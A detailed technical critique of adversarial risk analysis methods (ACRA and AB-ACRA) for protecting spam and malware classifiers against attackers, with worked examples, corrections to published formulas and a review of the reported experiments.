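The heuristic is the most likely answer. Naveiro and colleagues write that the attacker's values are the means of the distributions the defender uses to model them, and the defender's distribution for this belief has mean $r$. Naveiro's R package acAra, which is separate from the repository the paper links to for its experiments, also supports this answer. One function, *Get P_a(x) as seen by the adversary* (2019), draws the spammer's belief from a beta distribution with mean $r$. Another, *Get q's of particular email*, computes the terms of $r$ from naive Bayes word frequencies by summing over the possible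 originals.

The package is only indirect evidence because it doesn't match the published experiment. The function *Email Attacker* pads spam by picking at random from four words, and *Attacks Probability Distribution* gives the spammer the same utilities with or without an added word. Still, the spammer's belief centres on $r$ in both the package and the paper.

This matters because $r$ and naive Bayes can favour different words. Take a dictionary of three words, and again assume that 40% of mail is spam. "Free" appears in 50% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, "work" in 20% and 60%, and "meeting" in 1% and 20%. A spammer who wants to send a message that contains only "free" has these options:

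| Message sent | Probability of spam, naive Bayes | Spammer's belief, $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| free | 89% | 94% |
| free, work | 58% | 89% |
| free, meeting | 25% | 97% |

If both errors are equally bad, adding "meeting" gets the message past naive Bayes, but adding "work" doesn't. A spammer who aims at naive Bayes therefore adds "meeting", while one who believes $r$ adds "work", and naive Bayes catches the message.

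The difference arises because $r$ counts every possible original in full, including all the spam that contained only "free". The rarity of "meeting" in spam therefore hardly helps the spammer, who does better with a word that is very common in legitimate mail.

If the simulated spammer did aim at $r$, the attack on naive Bayes was weaker than it could have been, and changing one word could lower accuracy below 0.761. Aiming at $r$ might also help explain why the damage varied so much between splits. A spammer who doesn't pick words for their effect on naive Bayes could easily switch from a word that fools it to one that doesn't after a small change in the estimated frequencies.

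The consequences for ACRA are worse. With $k=0.1$, the setting that produced the 0.919, the chance that a simulated spammer adds "meeting" to "free" is at most about 0.1%. ACRA blocks "free, meeting" only if that chance is above about 2%. So a spammer who targets plain naive Bayes, like the one in the 2004 game, gets past both classifiers by adding the same word. With $k=1$, the chance rises to about 8%, and ACRA blocks the message.

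The word frequencies here are chosen to separate the two targets, and the effect may be much smaller with 54 words. But the example shows that the "worst-case" spammer needn't be the worst for ACRA, and that a large $k$ can be useful, although in the main tests a larger $k$ only lowered accuracy.

### A comparison with a game-theoretic classifier

Naveiro and colleagues acknowledge that a spammer who matches the defender's priors is a favourable case. They regard the spammer's belief about the filter as the hardest thing for the defender to assess, so in a second experiment they had the spammer act on a noisy version of the belief the defender expected.

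They compared ACRA with what they call the game-theoretic solution, which uses the same decision rule as ACRA but assumes, under common knowledge, that the spammer believes exactly $r$. They did not rerun the algorithm that Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004, in which the spammer looks for the minimum-cost change that gets past naive Bayes.

The two defenders disagree in the example above. The 2004 defender expects the spammer to turn "free" into "free, meeting", so it blocks that message and delivers "free, work". The defender who fixes the belief at $r$ blocks "free, work" and delivers "free, meeting".

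A game theorist could also object that this opponent doesn't play an equilibrium. In equilibrium, the spammer's belief about the filter would match what the filter does, but $r$ doesn't have to. The experiment is best read as a test of whether the defender should allow for uncertainty about the spammer's belief. It doesn't compare adversarial risk analysis with game theory in general, and it leaves out the Bayesian games that were already available.

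In one version, the spammer's belief came from a beta distribution with mean $r$ and variance $k_A\Delta$, where $\Delta$ also caps the defender's uncertainty. A larger $k_A$ makes the belief vary more around $r$. Naveiro and colleagues tested different combinations of the spammer's $k_A$ and the defender's $k$.

When $k_A$ was small, the fixed-belief classifier and ACRA with a small $k$ did about equally well. ACRA with a large $k$ did worse than the fixed-belief classifier, because it allowed for uncertainty that wasn't there. When $k_A$ was large, the fixed-belief classifier lost accuracy and ACRA was more accurate. For every combination of $k$ and $k_A$, ACRA's accuracy was above 0.89 and higher than that of naive Bayes.

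This pattern arises because a defender who is certain of the spammer's belief expects one alteration of each original and gives the others a probability of about zero. If the spammer's noisy belief favours a different word, the defender leaves the true original out of the sum. ACRA gives the other words some probability, so it can still recognise the altered message as likely spam.

Naveiro and colleagues note a weakness in their own test: the spammer's noise has the same beta shape that ACRA assumes. They therefore ran a second version in which they added uniform random noise between $-k_A$ and $k_A$ to the expected belief. ACRA was again more robust than naive Bayes, and its accuracy stayed above 0.87.

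This is a much harsher test in some cases. For a message with $r=0.9$ and $k_A=0.5$, the beta noise has a standard deviation of about 0.06 and the uniform noise about 0.29. The uniform noise can also push the belief as high as 1.4, which isn't a probability, and Naveiro and colleagues don't explain how they handled such values. It is also unclear whether each possible alteration of a message got its own random number. If they all shared one, the same word would still look best to the spammer, and the noise would affect only whether the spammer added it.

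ACRA keeps most of its advantage over naive Bayes even when the spammer's beliefs are noisy. Its accuracy floors of 0.89 and 0.87 correspond to about 127 and 150 errors in a test set of 1,150 messages. ACRA makes 93 errors when the defender's guess is right, and naive Bayes makes 275 under the original attack. The worst results under uniform noise may be slightly below the 0.886 that naive Bayes scores on clean mail.

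But random noise mostly makes the spammer less competent, because a spammer with noisy beliefs picks words that only seem to work. A spammer who has tested messages against the filter also departs from $r$, but systematically, in the direction that helps them most. Neither version of the experiment includes such a spammer.

### What the tests kept fixed

In every test, the spammer's gains and losses matched the defender's expectations. The true gain and loss were both exactly 5, the mean of the defender's priors, which had a standard deviation of only 0.1. The spammer's cost of a word and attitude to risk were also in the middle of the defender's ranges.

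Large errors in these numbers could matter a great deal, though small ones matter little. The spammer described earlier expects the filter to catch an unaltered message 90% of the time, and adds a word if it raises the chance of getting through from 10% to 13%. If the spammer gains only 1 by getting through and loses only 1 by getting caught, but still loses 0.5 by adding a word, the word has to raise that chance to about 29%. Such a spammer would leave much more spam unaltered, which is the kind of spam that ACRA is most likely to deliver by mistake. Under the defender's prior, this spammer is practically impossible, because a gain of 1 is 40 standard deviations below the mean.

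The defender also knew the limit on added words. Naveiro and colleagues did not test a spammer who broke the defender's assumptions, for example by adding three words when the defender expected at most two, or by deleting a suspicious word. They also altered rows of zeros and ones, so nobody had to write a message that still worked as an advertisement.

The choice of competitors also makes the results harder to interpret. Naive Bayes had no protection, and the game-theoretic classifier was a variant of ACRA. A defender who can simulate a spammer could also use the simulation to adversarially train naive Bayes. That filter would have been a natural comparison because it uses the same knowledge of the attacker. Without it, the tests can't separate the benefit of inferring the original messages from the benefit of knowing how the spammer behaves.

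Finally, Naveiro and colleagues test ACRA only against a spammer who doesn't react to its labels, whereas the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 experiments reacted over repeated rounds.

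## Sampling the originals when there are too many to list

ACRA runs a separate simulation for every original that could have produced the message. This was manageable for spam with one added word, but in the tests with two added words Naveiro and colleagues had to use a sample of the originals. Their sampling method needs a generative classifier. Gallego and colleagues extended the defence to discriminative classifiers with AB-ACRA, which draws originals from their distribution given the observed instance. The draws are sound, but the rule for turning them into a label is slightly wrong for integrity attacks, and the error can reverse the label.

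### The cost of the exact sum

To estimate one attack probability, the defender simulates $K$ attackers. With $|\mathcal X'|$ possible originals and a cost of $G$ per simulated attacker, labelling one message costs

$$K\cdot|\mathcal X'|\cdot G$$

A message with $m$ dictionary words has $m+1$ possible originals if the spammer can add at most one word, and $1+m+m(m-1)/2$ if the spammer can add at most two. A dictionary of 54 words therefore gives at most 55 possible originals in the first case and 1,486 in the second.

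Most messages contain far fewer than 54 of the words. But $G$ grows too, because each simulated spammer compares every available alteration. For a message with ten dictionary words and $K=1000$, the work is as follows:

| Words the spammer can add | Possible originals | Options per simulated spammer | Options compared in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 11 | 45 or 46 | 505,000 |
| up to two | 56 | 991 to 1,082 | 60 million |

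Allowing a second word therefore multiplies the work by about 120. If the attacker can change any number of words, all $2^{54}$ patterns are possible originals.

The problem is worse for images. Gallego Alcalá gives the example of handwritten digits stored as 28 × 28 pixels, where each pixel has one of 256 grey levels. Even if the attacker can change only one pixel, an image has 199,921 possible originals.

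A defender can use knowledge of the application to shorten the list of possible originals, for instance by assuming that spammers can't use certain words. Naveiro and colleagues also suggest estimating the attack probability carefully for some pairs of original and observed messages, then fitting a regression model to predict the rest.

### Drawing originals by their frequency

The ACRA sum is an average of attack probabilities over spam messages, so the defender could estimate it by drawing spam patterns from $p(x\mid +)$ and averaging their attack probabilities. However, almost all of the draws would contribute zero because they could not be originals of the message that arrived.

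Importance sampling avoids this by drawing from a more useful distribution and correcting for the change. Naveiro and colleagues draw only from the possible originals, in proportion to how common each one is among spam. Let $Q=\sum_{x\in\mathcal X'}p(x\mid +)$ be their combined frequency. The estimate from $N$ draws is then

$$\tilde I=\frac{Q}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_A(x'\mid x_n,+)$$

In the two-word example, the message "offer, meeting" has $Q=0.08+0.72+0.02=0.82$. About 88% of draws are "offer", which has an attack probability of 0.7. Another 10% are the message itself, with an attack probability of 1, and the remaining 2% are "meeting", with an attack probability of 0. The average attack probability over the draws is 0.712, and multiplying it by $Q$ gives 0.584, the same as the exact sum.

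The defender now needs $K\cdot N$ simulations however many originals there are. Computing $Q$ still requires going through every original, but with naive Bayes each frequency takes only a quick multiplication.

The defender could also avoid sampling originals at random. Attack probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so simulating only the most common originals gives a lower and an upper bound on the sum. In the example, simulating only "offer" puts the sum between 0.504 and 0.604. This range is above the threshold $t$, which is 0.09 with equal errors, so the defender can block the message without simulating anything else. This would work well whenever a few originals account for most of $Q$.

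### A rule for stopping early

Naveiro and colleagues save more time by checking the estimate after every draw. If $\tilde I_m$ is the estimate after $m$ draws and $\tilde\Delta_m$ measures its uncertainty, the defender blocks the message as soon as

$$\tilde I_m-2\tilde\Delta_m>t$$

A message that never meets this condition within the $N$ draws goes through.

The formula they print for the uncertainty is

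$$\tilde\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N}Q^2\,p_A(x'\mid x_n,+)^2-N\tilde I^2}{N-1}}$$

This is the standard deviation of a single term. The uncertainty of an average of $N$ terms is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt N$, so the printed rule uses an uncertainty that does not shrink toward zero as draws accumulate. Suppose every attack probability is 0 or 1, as in the 2004 game, and the attacker turns a share $f$ of the spam in $\mathcal X'$ into $x'$. With many draws, $\tilde I$ approaches $fQ$ and $\tilde\Delta$ approaches $Q\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so the left-hand side is positive only if $f$ is above 0.8. At $f=0.7$, even a defender with a very low threshold would deliver the message, unless early draws had by chance already triggered the rule.

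Such runs are common, because two identical draws make $\tilde\Delta$ zero. In the two-word example, the first two draws match 78% of the time. The rule then stops immediately, which is harmless in this example because blocking is correct.

The paper's formula for updating $\tilde I_m$ also leaves out $Q$. This must be a misprint, because without $Q$ the defender would compare an average attack probability with a threshold proportional to the frequency of one exact pattern of 54 words, and block nearly everything.

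### Accuracy and speed

Naveiro and colleagues tested the sampler on the one-word attack, with $k=0.1$, $K=1000$ and equal errors. They set $N$ as a fraction of the number of possible originals.

| Draws per possible original | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Median speed-up | Mean speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full sum | 0.919 | 0.019 | 0.177 | | |
| 0.75 | 0.912 | 0.032 | 0.174 | 1.31 | 4.86 |
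| 0.50 | 0.905 | 0.027 | 0.199 | 2.00 | 5.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.885 | 0.021 | 0.260 | 3.69 | 6.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.841 | 0.016 | 0.370 | not given | not given |

In a test set of 1,150 messages, the full sum over originals makes 93 errors. Sampling makes 109 errors with half as many draws as originals and 183 with a tenth as many, while naive Bayes makes 275. The standard deviation of accuracy between splits also rises, from 0.010 for the full sum to 0.047 with a tenth as many draws. A message with ten dictionary words has 11 originals, so a tenth is about one draw, and with one draw the formula for $\tilde\Delta$ divides by zero. Naveiro and colleagues don't explain how they handled this.

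With 0.75 draws per original, the sampler blocks 3.2% of legitimate mail, compared with 1.9% for the full sum, even though more draws should bring both error rates closer to those of the full sum. With fewer draws, the sampler blocks less spam and less legitimate mail. The stopping rule is probably the cause, since a single success is enough to block a message and each extra draw gives the defender another chance to block it, whether or not it is spam.

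The mean speed-up is much higher than the median because the rule stops after a few draws for some messages. The mean overstates how much faster the defender processes all the mail. At 0.50, the error rates imply that the defender delivers about two thirds of the messages, each after using all its draws. If messages take about equally long on average, the total time can't fall below a third of the original, so the overall speed-up is at most threefold. A matching rule that delivers a message as soon as $\tilde I_m+2\tilde\Delta_m<t$ would save time on legitimate mail too.

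The terms of the sum are independent, so several processors can compute them at once. With 16 cores, 0.50 draws per original and no early stopping, Naveiro and colleagues report a mean speed-up of 4.9. If they measured this against the full sum, as they did their other speed-ups, halving the simulations accounts for a factor of 2 and the 16 cores for only about 2.4.

### Averaging a discriminative classifier over originals

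With a discriminative classifier, the defender has no $p(x\mid y)$ to put into the ACRA sum. Gallego and colleagues begin by supposing that the defender knows what the attacker did and can undo it. The defender would then recover $x$ and choose a label using $p(y\mid x)$. In practice the original is unknown, so the defender draws $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from $p(x\mid x')$, the distribution of originals given the observed instance, and averages the classifier's output:

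$$\hat y^{*}(x')=\arg\max_{\hat y}\sum_{i=1}^{k}u(\hat y,y_i)\,\Big[\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x_n)\Big]$$

The defender can keep using an already trained classifier, and the method works for any number of classes.

The difficulty is obtaining $p(x\mid x')$. Naveiro Flores describes two shortcuts. One gives equal weight to every instance within some distance of $x'$, and the other excludes $x'$ itself and weights each remaining instance in inverse proportion to its distance. Both reflect the idea that larger changes are harder for the attacker. For "offer, meeting", with changes of at most one word, both shortcuts give a 47% probability of spam, the same as naive Bayes, and the disguise works. A model of the attacker corrects their mistake, which is to treat "meeting" as just as likely an original as "offer" even though no spammer in the example adds "offer".

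### An attacker facing several classes

AB-ACRA must generate clean instances and simulate what the attacker does to them. It draws the clean instances from a model of $p(x)$ learned from untainted data. For this model, Naveiro Flores mentions generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce imitation examples, and energy-based models, which learn to score how plausible an input is.

To simulate the attack on $x$, the defender first draws a label from $p(y\mid x)$. If the label is innocent, the instance stays as it is. If it is one of the $l$ malicious classes, the defender draws an imaginary attacker, who picks the version $z$ with the highest expected utility:

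$$x'(x,y_i)=\arg\max_{z}\sum_{c=l+1}^{k}u_A(y_c,y_i)\,P_c(z)$$

Here $P_c(z)$ is the attacker's probability that the defender will label $z$ as class $c$. The sum covers only the innocent classes because in this model the attacker gains nothing when one kind of malware is mistaken for another. The attacker's utilities and beliefs follow the beta distributions described earlier.

For simplicity, the model also assumes that altering an instance carries no penalty for the attacker. ACRA's simulated spammer added a word only if it raised the chance of getting through by about 28%, whereas this attacker accepts any improvement. Unaltered malicious instances are therefore rare in the model, and appear only when the attacker thinks the original already has the best chance of passing.

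If there is only one innocent class, the attacker's utilities don't matter. Every option has the same positive factor $u_A$, so the attacker picks the version that seems most likely to pass. Gallego Alcalá uses the same simplification for two classes. In this case, the defender can model what attackers believe about the classifier without estimating how much they gain.

### Keeping the draws that match

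The defender can now simulate the whole process forwards, from original to observed instance, but has to reason backwards. Rejection sampling does this by trial and error. The defender draws an original $x$ from $p(x)$, simulates what the attacker would make of it, and keeps $x$ only if the result is exactly the $x'$ that arrived. The proof that the kept draws have the right distribution takes one line:

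$$p(x\mid\text{kept})\;\propto\;p(\text{kept}\mid x)\,p(x)\;=\;p(X'=x'\mid X=x)\,p(x)\;\propto\;p(X=x\mid X'=x')$$

The equality holds because the defender keeps $x$ exactly when the simulated attacker turns it into $x'$, and the last step is Bayes' rule. The defender only has to simulate attacks and doesn't need a formula for the attack probability. Methods with this property are called likelihood-free.

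Exact matches are rare when there are many features, and impossible in practice when features are continuous. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) therefore keeps $x$ if the distance $\varphi$ between the simulated instance $\tilde x'$ and the real one, $x'$, is below a tolerance. With many features, even close matches are rare, so the defender usually compares the summary statistics $s(\tilde x')$ and $s(x')$, a few numbers meant to capture what matters about an instance.

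To obtain one original, AB-ACRA repeats these steps:

1. Draw an instance $x$ from $p(x)$.
2. Draw a label $y$ from the classifier's $p(y\mid x)$.
3. If $y$ is innocent, set $\tilde x'=x$.
4. If $y$ is malicious, draw an attacker's utilities and beliefs and set $\tilde x'$ to that attacker's best alteration of $x$.
5. Compute the distance between $s(\tilde x')$ and $s(x')$.
6. If the distance is greater than the tolerance, start again. Otherwise return $x$.

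The pseudocode accepts a distance equal to the tolerance, while the accompanying text requires the distance to be strictly below it. This matters when the distance counts differing features. With a tolerance of 1, the pseudocode accepts instances that differ in one feature, but the rule in the text accepts only exact matches.

### The sampler on the two-word example

The earlier "offer" and "meeting" example is small enough for exact matching. Suppose again that spammers add "meeting" to 70% of spam that says only "offer", and that nobody adds "offer". Out of 10,000 draws, the expected numbers are:

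| Original drawn | Draws | Label drawn: spam | Label drawn: legitimate | Kept as "offer, meeting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| offer, meeting | 680 | 320 | 360 | 680 |
| offer | 3,120 | 2,880 | 240 | 2,016 |
| meeting | 3,320 | 80 | 3,240 | 0 |
| neither | 2,880 | 720 | 2,160 | 0 |

The defender keeps 2,696 draws, about 27%. That is also the share of real mail that arrives as "offer, meeting", because the acceptance rate of exact matching always equals the probability of receiving $x'$. Of the kept originals, 75% are "offer" and 25% are "offer, meeting", which agrees with the exact calculation.

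AB-ACRA now averages the classifier's output over these originals. The classifier gives "offer" a 92.3% probability of being spam and "offer, meeting" 47.1%, so the average is

$$0.748\times0.923+0.252\times0.471\approx0.81$$

But the exact answer was 87%. More draws won't remove the difference, since these are already the expected numbers.

### Why averaging gives the wrong probability

In the table, all 2,016 of the kept "offer" originals are spam, because nobody pads legitimate mail. The classifier's 92.3% is too low for them because it is based on all 3,120 messages that contain "offer", including 240 legitimate ones that could never have arrived with "meeting" added.

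In general, the probability the defender wants is

$$p(y\mid X'=x')=\sum_{x}p(y\mid x,x')\,p(x\mid x')$$

The averaging rule replaces $p(y\mid x,x')$ with $p(y\mid x)$. That is exact only if the label is independent of the observed instance once the original is known. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y\mid x,x')=\frac{p_A(x'\mid x,y)\,p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{j}p_A(x'\mid x,y_j)\,p(y_j\mid x)}$$

so the attacker would have to be equally likely to turn $x$ into $x'$ whatever its label. An integrity attack violates this by definition. If $x'$ differs from $x$, someone altered the instance, and it must be malicious.

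The thought experiment behind the averaging rule has the same problem. A defender who knew that the attacker had altered a message, and who could undo the change, wouldn't need the classifier to decide whether the message was spam.

The rule also errs in the other direction. When $x=x'$, it ignores the malicious instances that attackers would have changed into something else. Messages that say only "offer" show this most clearly, since in the example they always arrive unaltered:

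| Message received | Averaging rule | Exact probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| offer, meeting | 81% | 87% |
| offer | 92% | 78% |

If both errors are equally bad, the defender blocks both messages under either rule. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, which puts the threshold at about 85%, a defender using the averaging rule gets both labels wrong, delivering the padded message and blocking the unpadded one. Over all mail in the example, the averaging rule yields an average utility of 0.11 per message, compared with 0.27 for the exact probabilities and 0.20 for delivering everything.

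A confident classifier reduces only the error for altered originals. If it gives each of them at least a 99% chance of being spam, averaging understates that chance by at most 1 point. The error for unaltered originals can still be large. Suppose a message has a 99% probability of being spam in clean mail, attackers disguise 99% of such spam, and no other original could have produced the message. The exact probability that it is spam is about 50%, but the averaging rule gives 99%.

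Because the averaging rule ignores the missing spam, it keeps messages that say only "offer" at 92% no matter how sure the defender is that spammers pad them, as long as some still arrive. This makes it safer than ACRA when the defender overestimates how often attackers act, but it doesn't reduce false positives as ACRA does.

### Keeping the label

The correction needs no extra simulation. The sampler already draws a label with every original and uses it to decide whether to attack. If the defender keeps that label instead of discarding it, the kept pairs follow

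$$p(x,y\mid\text{kept})\;\propto\;p_A(x'\mid x,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,p(x)\;\propto\;p(x,y\mid X'=x')$$

and the share of kept draws with label $y$ estimates $p(y\mid X'=x')$ directly. In the example, 2,336 of the 2,696 kept labels are spam, which gives 87%.

Individual labels are noisier than probabilities. For "offer, meeting", a defender using labels would need about three times as many kept draws to match the sampling error of the averaging rule. This could matter if each draw takes a lot of computation. Extra draws reduce noise, but they cannot correct a biased rule.

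The same correction applies to an exact sum. A defender with a discriminative classifier and a model of $p(x)$ can score each label by

$$\sum_{x\in\mathcal X'}p_A(x'\mid x,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$$

This equals the ACRA sum, since $p(y\mid x)\,p(x)=p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$. The same principle therefore applies to both kinds of classifier, and only the way of obtaining these products differs.

In 2020, Gallego and colleagues stated the averaging rule without an independence condition, and Naveiro Flores's thesis repeats it in the same form. Gallego Alcalá's 2021 thesis is more careful. It distinguishes $p(y\mid X=x')$ from $p(y\mid X'=x')$ and keeps the attack probability conditional on the label. It protects discriminative classifiers during training instead of by averaging. In the abstract of the version published in *Statistical Science* in 2024, Gallego and colleagues still describe sampling originals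 given the observed instance as a key ingredient. For an integrity attack, those samples are enough only if they include the labels.

### Why few draws match when there are many features

The acceptance rate equals the probability of receiving exactly $x'$, which shrinks rapidly as the number of features grows. If each of 54 words independently has an 80% chance of matching, all of them match in about one draw in 171,000. Accepting up to two mismatches raises the rate to about one in 1,600. Rarer messages take longer to match, so an attacker can slow the defender down by sending unusual ones.

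A tolerance speeds up sampling by treating different messages as if they were the same. In the two-word example, suppose the defender also accepts simulated messages that differ from "offer, meeting" by one word, and that spammers don't alter spam containing neither word. The acceptance rate rises from 27% to 71%. But the accepted draws now include thousands of legitimate messages that contain only "meeting", and the estimated probability of spam falls from 87% to 46%, even if the defender keeps the labels.

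Summary statistics lose information in a similar way. If the summary records only whether "offer" is present, the defender can't distinguish the padded message from the unpadded one and gives both an 84% probability of spam. With a penalty of 10 for blocking real mail, the defender delivers both. If the summary records only whether "meeting" is present, the estimate for the padded message falls to 40%. A summary is harmless only if the defender could learn nothing more about the original and its label from the omitted features.

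With a larger dictionary, using a summary can also remove the limit on what the attacker can change. Suppose the defender compares only 12 of the 54 words. If each has an 80% chance of matching, about 7% of draws match on all 12, which is a workable rate. But an accepted original can differ from the observed message in any of the other 42 words, even if the attacker could have added only one. Most accepted originals could not have produced the message, so the defender averages mainly over messages that only match it on those 12 words. For malware, Gallego and colleagues choose the features that count most in the classifier, which at least preserves much of what separates the classes.

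A defender can avoid much of this waste when the attacker can make only a few changes. AB-ACRA draws originals from all possible inputs, although only a short list could have led to $x'$. A defender who draws only from that list, in proportion to $p(x)$, needs no tolerance or summary. This raises the acceptance rate from 27% to 38% in the two-word example, and the improvement would usually be far larger with 54 words. For a single added word, the defender can compute the exact sum above.

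This requires relative values of $p(x)$. An energy-based model provides them, but a generative adversarial network only generates examples. ABC is therefore most useful when the attacker can change a great deal, or when the defender can sample inputs but can't calculate how probable each one is.

### Learning from the simulations in advance

Gallego and colleagues describe their own version of ABC as "vanilla", and in 2024 they call it an initial procedure. An obvious improvement is to reuse the simulations. Steps 1 to 4 don't depend on the message that arrived, so the defender can simulate a large pool of originals, labels and altered instances in advance, then search it for matches whenever a message comes in. This avoids simulating attackers for each message, but matches remain rare. Arce and colleagues later avoid accepting or rejecting by weighting the training data.

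Neural posterior estimation, a newer likelihood-free method, replaces the search with a neural network. The defender trains the network on simulated pairs of original and altered instances to output a distribution $q(x\mid\tilde x')$ over originals for any $\tilde x'$. Training maximises the average of $\log q(x\mid\tilde x')$ over the simulated pairs. With enough data and a flexible enough network, $q$ approaches the true distribution. Training uses every simulation, including those that ABC would reject, and doesn't need a tolerance or hand-picked summary statistics. The trained network can produce originals for a new message almost instantly.

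The network will be least reliable for messages unlike those in the simulations, and an attacker who departs from the defender's model is likely to send such messages. With ABC, a slow search at least shows the defender that matches are scarce. The network returns an answer for any message, so the defender would need a separate check to notice an unusual one.

For classification, the defender can instead train the network to predict the label from $\tilde x'$ without recovering the original. If the network learns from simulated labels and altered instances in realistic proportions, it estimates $p(y\mid X'=x')$ directly, which avoids the averaging problem. The defender doesn't need a model of $p(x)$, because the originals and their true labels can come from the training set, with simulated attackers altering the malicious ones. This amounts to adversarial training with attacks drawn from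 a probabilistic model of the attacker.

Gallego Alcalá similarly moves the work into training. The method trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked examples, and adds noise to the training steps to obtain several plausible sets of model parameters, whose predictions the defender then averages. On attacked mail from Spambase, logistic regression and a neural network protected this way reached accuracies of 0.946 and 0.960. Without protection, they had scored 0.931 and 0.937 on clean mail. These figures can't be compared directly with ACRA's 0.919, because the underlying classifiers and the simulated attack were different, but they make it harder to justify running simulations for every message.

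The 2024 abstract also recommends an approach at the training stage for large problems. This requires retraining whenever the attacker model changes, which is a minor drawback for a spam filter that trains in minutes but a bigger one for a large network. Simulating attackers for each input is also least practical for large networks.

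## Malware tests

Gallego and colleagues tested AB-ACRA on a harder problem than spam detection, sorting Windows programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless files with a discriminative classifier. In their 2020 tests, an attacker changed one feature of each malicious file. The unprotected classifier's accuracy fell to 0.52, while AB-ACRA reached 0.66. The abstract of their 2024 journal version lists malware detection first among the applications but gives no accuracies.

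### The files and the damage

Naveiro Flores describes the same experiment. Half the files were malware. The malware came from VirusTotal, a service that scans and collects suspicious files, and the harmless programs came from the Program Files folders of clean copies of Windows 7 and 8. Each file had 76 features, each coded as zero or one. Some features record whether the program's code contains a particular processor instruction, register (a storage slot in the processor), keyword or request to the operating system. Others record the symbols and imported functions listed in the file's header.

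The classifier was multinomial regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, with a penalty that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero. Gallego and colleagues trained it on a random 80% of the files, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times. In an initial demonstration without any defence, accuracy fell as the attacker altered more features:

| Features altered | Accuracy |
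|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 42% |

Labelling every file harmless would be right 50% of the time, so after three alterations the classifier is worse than having none.

If the attacker alters only malware, the table also implies that the classifier mistakes at least 16% of harmless programs for malware, even before any attack. Its accuracy on harmless files would stay the same throughout, and since these make up about half the test set, an overall accuracy of 42% means that at most 84% of them get the right label. That false-alarm rate is too high for a commercial antivirus product. The test can therefore show whether the defence recovers lost accuracy, but it gives little evidence of how the defence would work on top of a good detector.

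The harmless files may also have made the task artificial. Programs from the same folder of a Windows installation probably share authors and development tools, so the classifier could have learned to recognise signs of that shared origin instead of signs that a file is harmless. Because the split was random, the test files resemble the training files more than future malware would.

### One altered feature

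In the main comparison the attacker could change at most one feature, which gives 77 options for each file, including leaving it alone. Three classifiers then labelled the altered files, and a fourth row gives the unprotected classifier's score on clean files:

| Defence | Test files | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | clean | 0.68 |
| none | attacked | 0.52 |
| all files one change away equally likely | attacked | 0.52 |
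| AB-ACRA | attacked | 0.66 |

AB-ACRA raises the score under attack from 0.52 to 0.66, recovering 14 of the 16 percentage points lost to the attack. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the random splitting of the data can't explain the difference.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much malware got through. The defender in this test values every correct label at 1 and every error at 0, so calling a trojan a virus counts as heavily as calling it harmless, but the attacker gains only when malware is labelled harmless. Gallego and colleagues don't report a false negative rate, which would have separated the two kinds of error.

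Unlike ACRA in the main spam test, AB-ACRA did not beat the unprotected classifier's score on clean data. This may be partly because its averaging rule leaves out malware that attackers have changed into something else. Keeping the sampled labels might have raised AB-ACRA's score of 0.66.

### Why the uniform defence didn't help

The third row of the table is the most informative because that defence also averages over possible originals. It has no model of the attacker and treats all 76 files that differ from the observed one by a single feature as equally likely. It did no better than using no defence, which suggests that averaging alone does not protect a classifier.

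It fails because only one of those 76 files is the true original. Suppose the classifier gives the original file a 73% chance of being malware, and the attacker lowers this to 27% by changing one feature. Undoing that change brings the estimate back to 73%, but the other 75 candidates still contain it. If they average 27%, the defender ends up with

$$\frac{0.73+75\times0.27}{76}\approx0.28$$

The defender has to give the true original far more weight than 1 in 76, and the attacker model is meant to supply that weight.

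So the comparison supports the defence's central claim, but less strongly than it seems to. AB-ACRA also draws its originals from a model of what clean files look like, which the uniform defence lacks. The uniform defence gives an original with a rare combination of features as much weight as a common one, while AB-ACRA gives it hardly any. This difference could account for part of the improvement. Gallego and colleagues could have tested this by running AB-ACRA without the simulated attacker, so that the defender only averages over typical clean files that resemble the observed one.

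The simulated attacker also happens to be best informed about the uniform defence. It estimates the chance that a file will pass by averaging the classifier's output over a random 40 of the 76 files one change away, and the uniform defence averages over all 76. The attacker can therefore predict the uniform defence's output almost exactly, and the unprotected classifier's nearly as well, since averaging changes that output so little. Its estimates are wrong for AB-ACRA. This makes it the worst case only for AB-ACRA's two competitors, although the paper calls it a worst-case adversary.

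### Twelve features, tolerance and sample size

Gallego and colleagues used the classifier's 12 most heavily weighted features as summary statistics. The tolerance limits how many of these features may differ between a simulated file and the observed one.

There are $2^{12}=4096$ possible summaries. Including the target itself, 13 of them lie within distance 1 of any given target, and 79 lie within distance 2. A tolerance of 2 is less strict than these counts suggest, because files resemble each other much more than random rows of zeros and ones do. If each feature matched independently 80% of the time, about 27% of simulated files would fall within distance 1 and 56% within distance 2.

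Gallego and colleagues tried tolerances from 1 to 7. Accuracy rose as they tightened the tolerance, but each label took more computation. At a tolerance of 7, 3,302 of the 4,096 summaries count as a match, so the label hardly depends on the file. They used a tolerance of 1 to get the 0.66, which allows one difference if they followed their pseudocode and none if they followed their text.

The real attacker changed only one feature, so if one difference is allowed, a clean file with the same summary as the true original is close enough even without a simulated attack. The defender can then find the right kind of original without predicting the attack, which is another reason to run the test with the simulated attacker switched off.

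The number of sampled originals had less effect. At a tolerance of 2, AB-ACRA beat the unprotected classifier using only five originals per file, and accuracy soon levelled off as Gallego and colleagues increased the number towards 100. This is plausible because each original contributes a full set of class probabilities, so a few give a usable average.

Even five originals require a fair amount of computation. For every malicious file it draws, the defender estimates an attacker's belief about 77 versions, using 40 classifier outputs for each, or 3,080 in all. If the defender stores the results, sampling saves no computation here, because the 77 versions share most of their neighbours and computing every average exactly requires only 2,927 different outputs.

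The only information AB-ACRA uses about an observed file is its 12-feature summary, so two files with the same summary have the same class probabilities, apart from sampling noise. The defender could therefore compute a label for each of the 4,096 possible summaries in advance and look it up when a file arrives.

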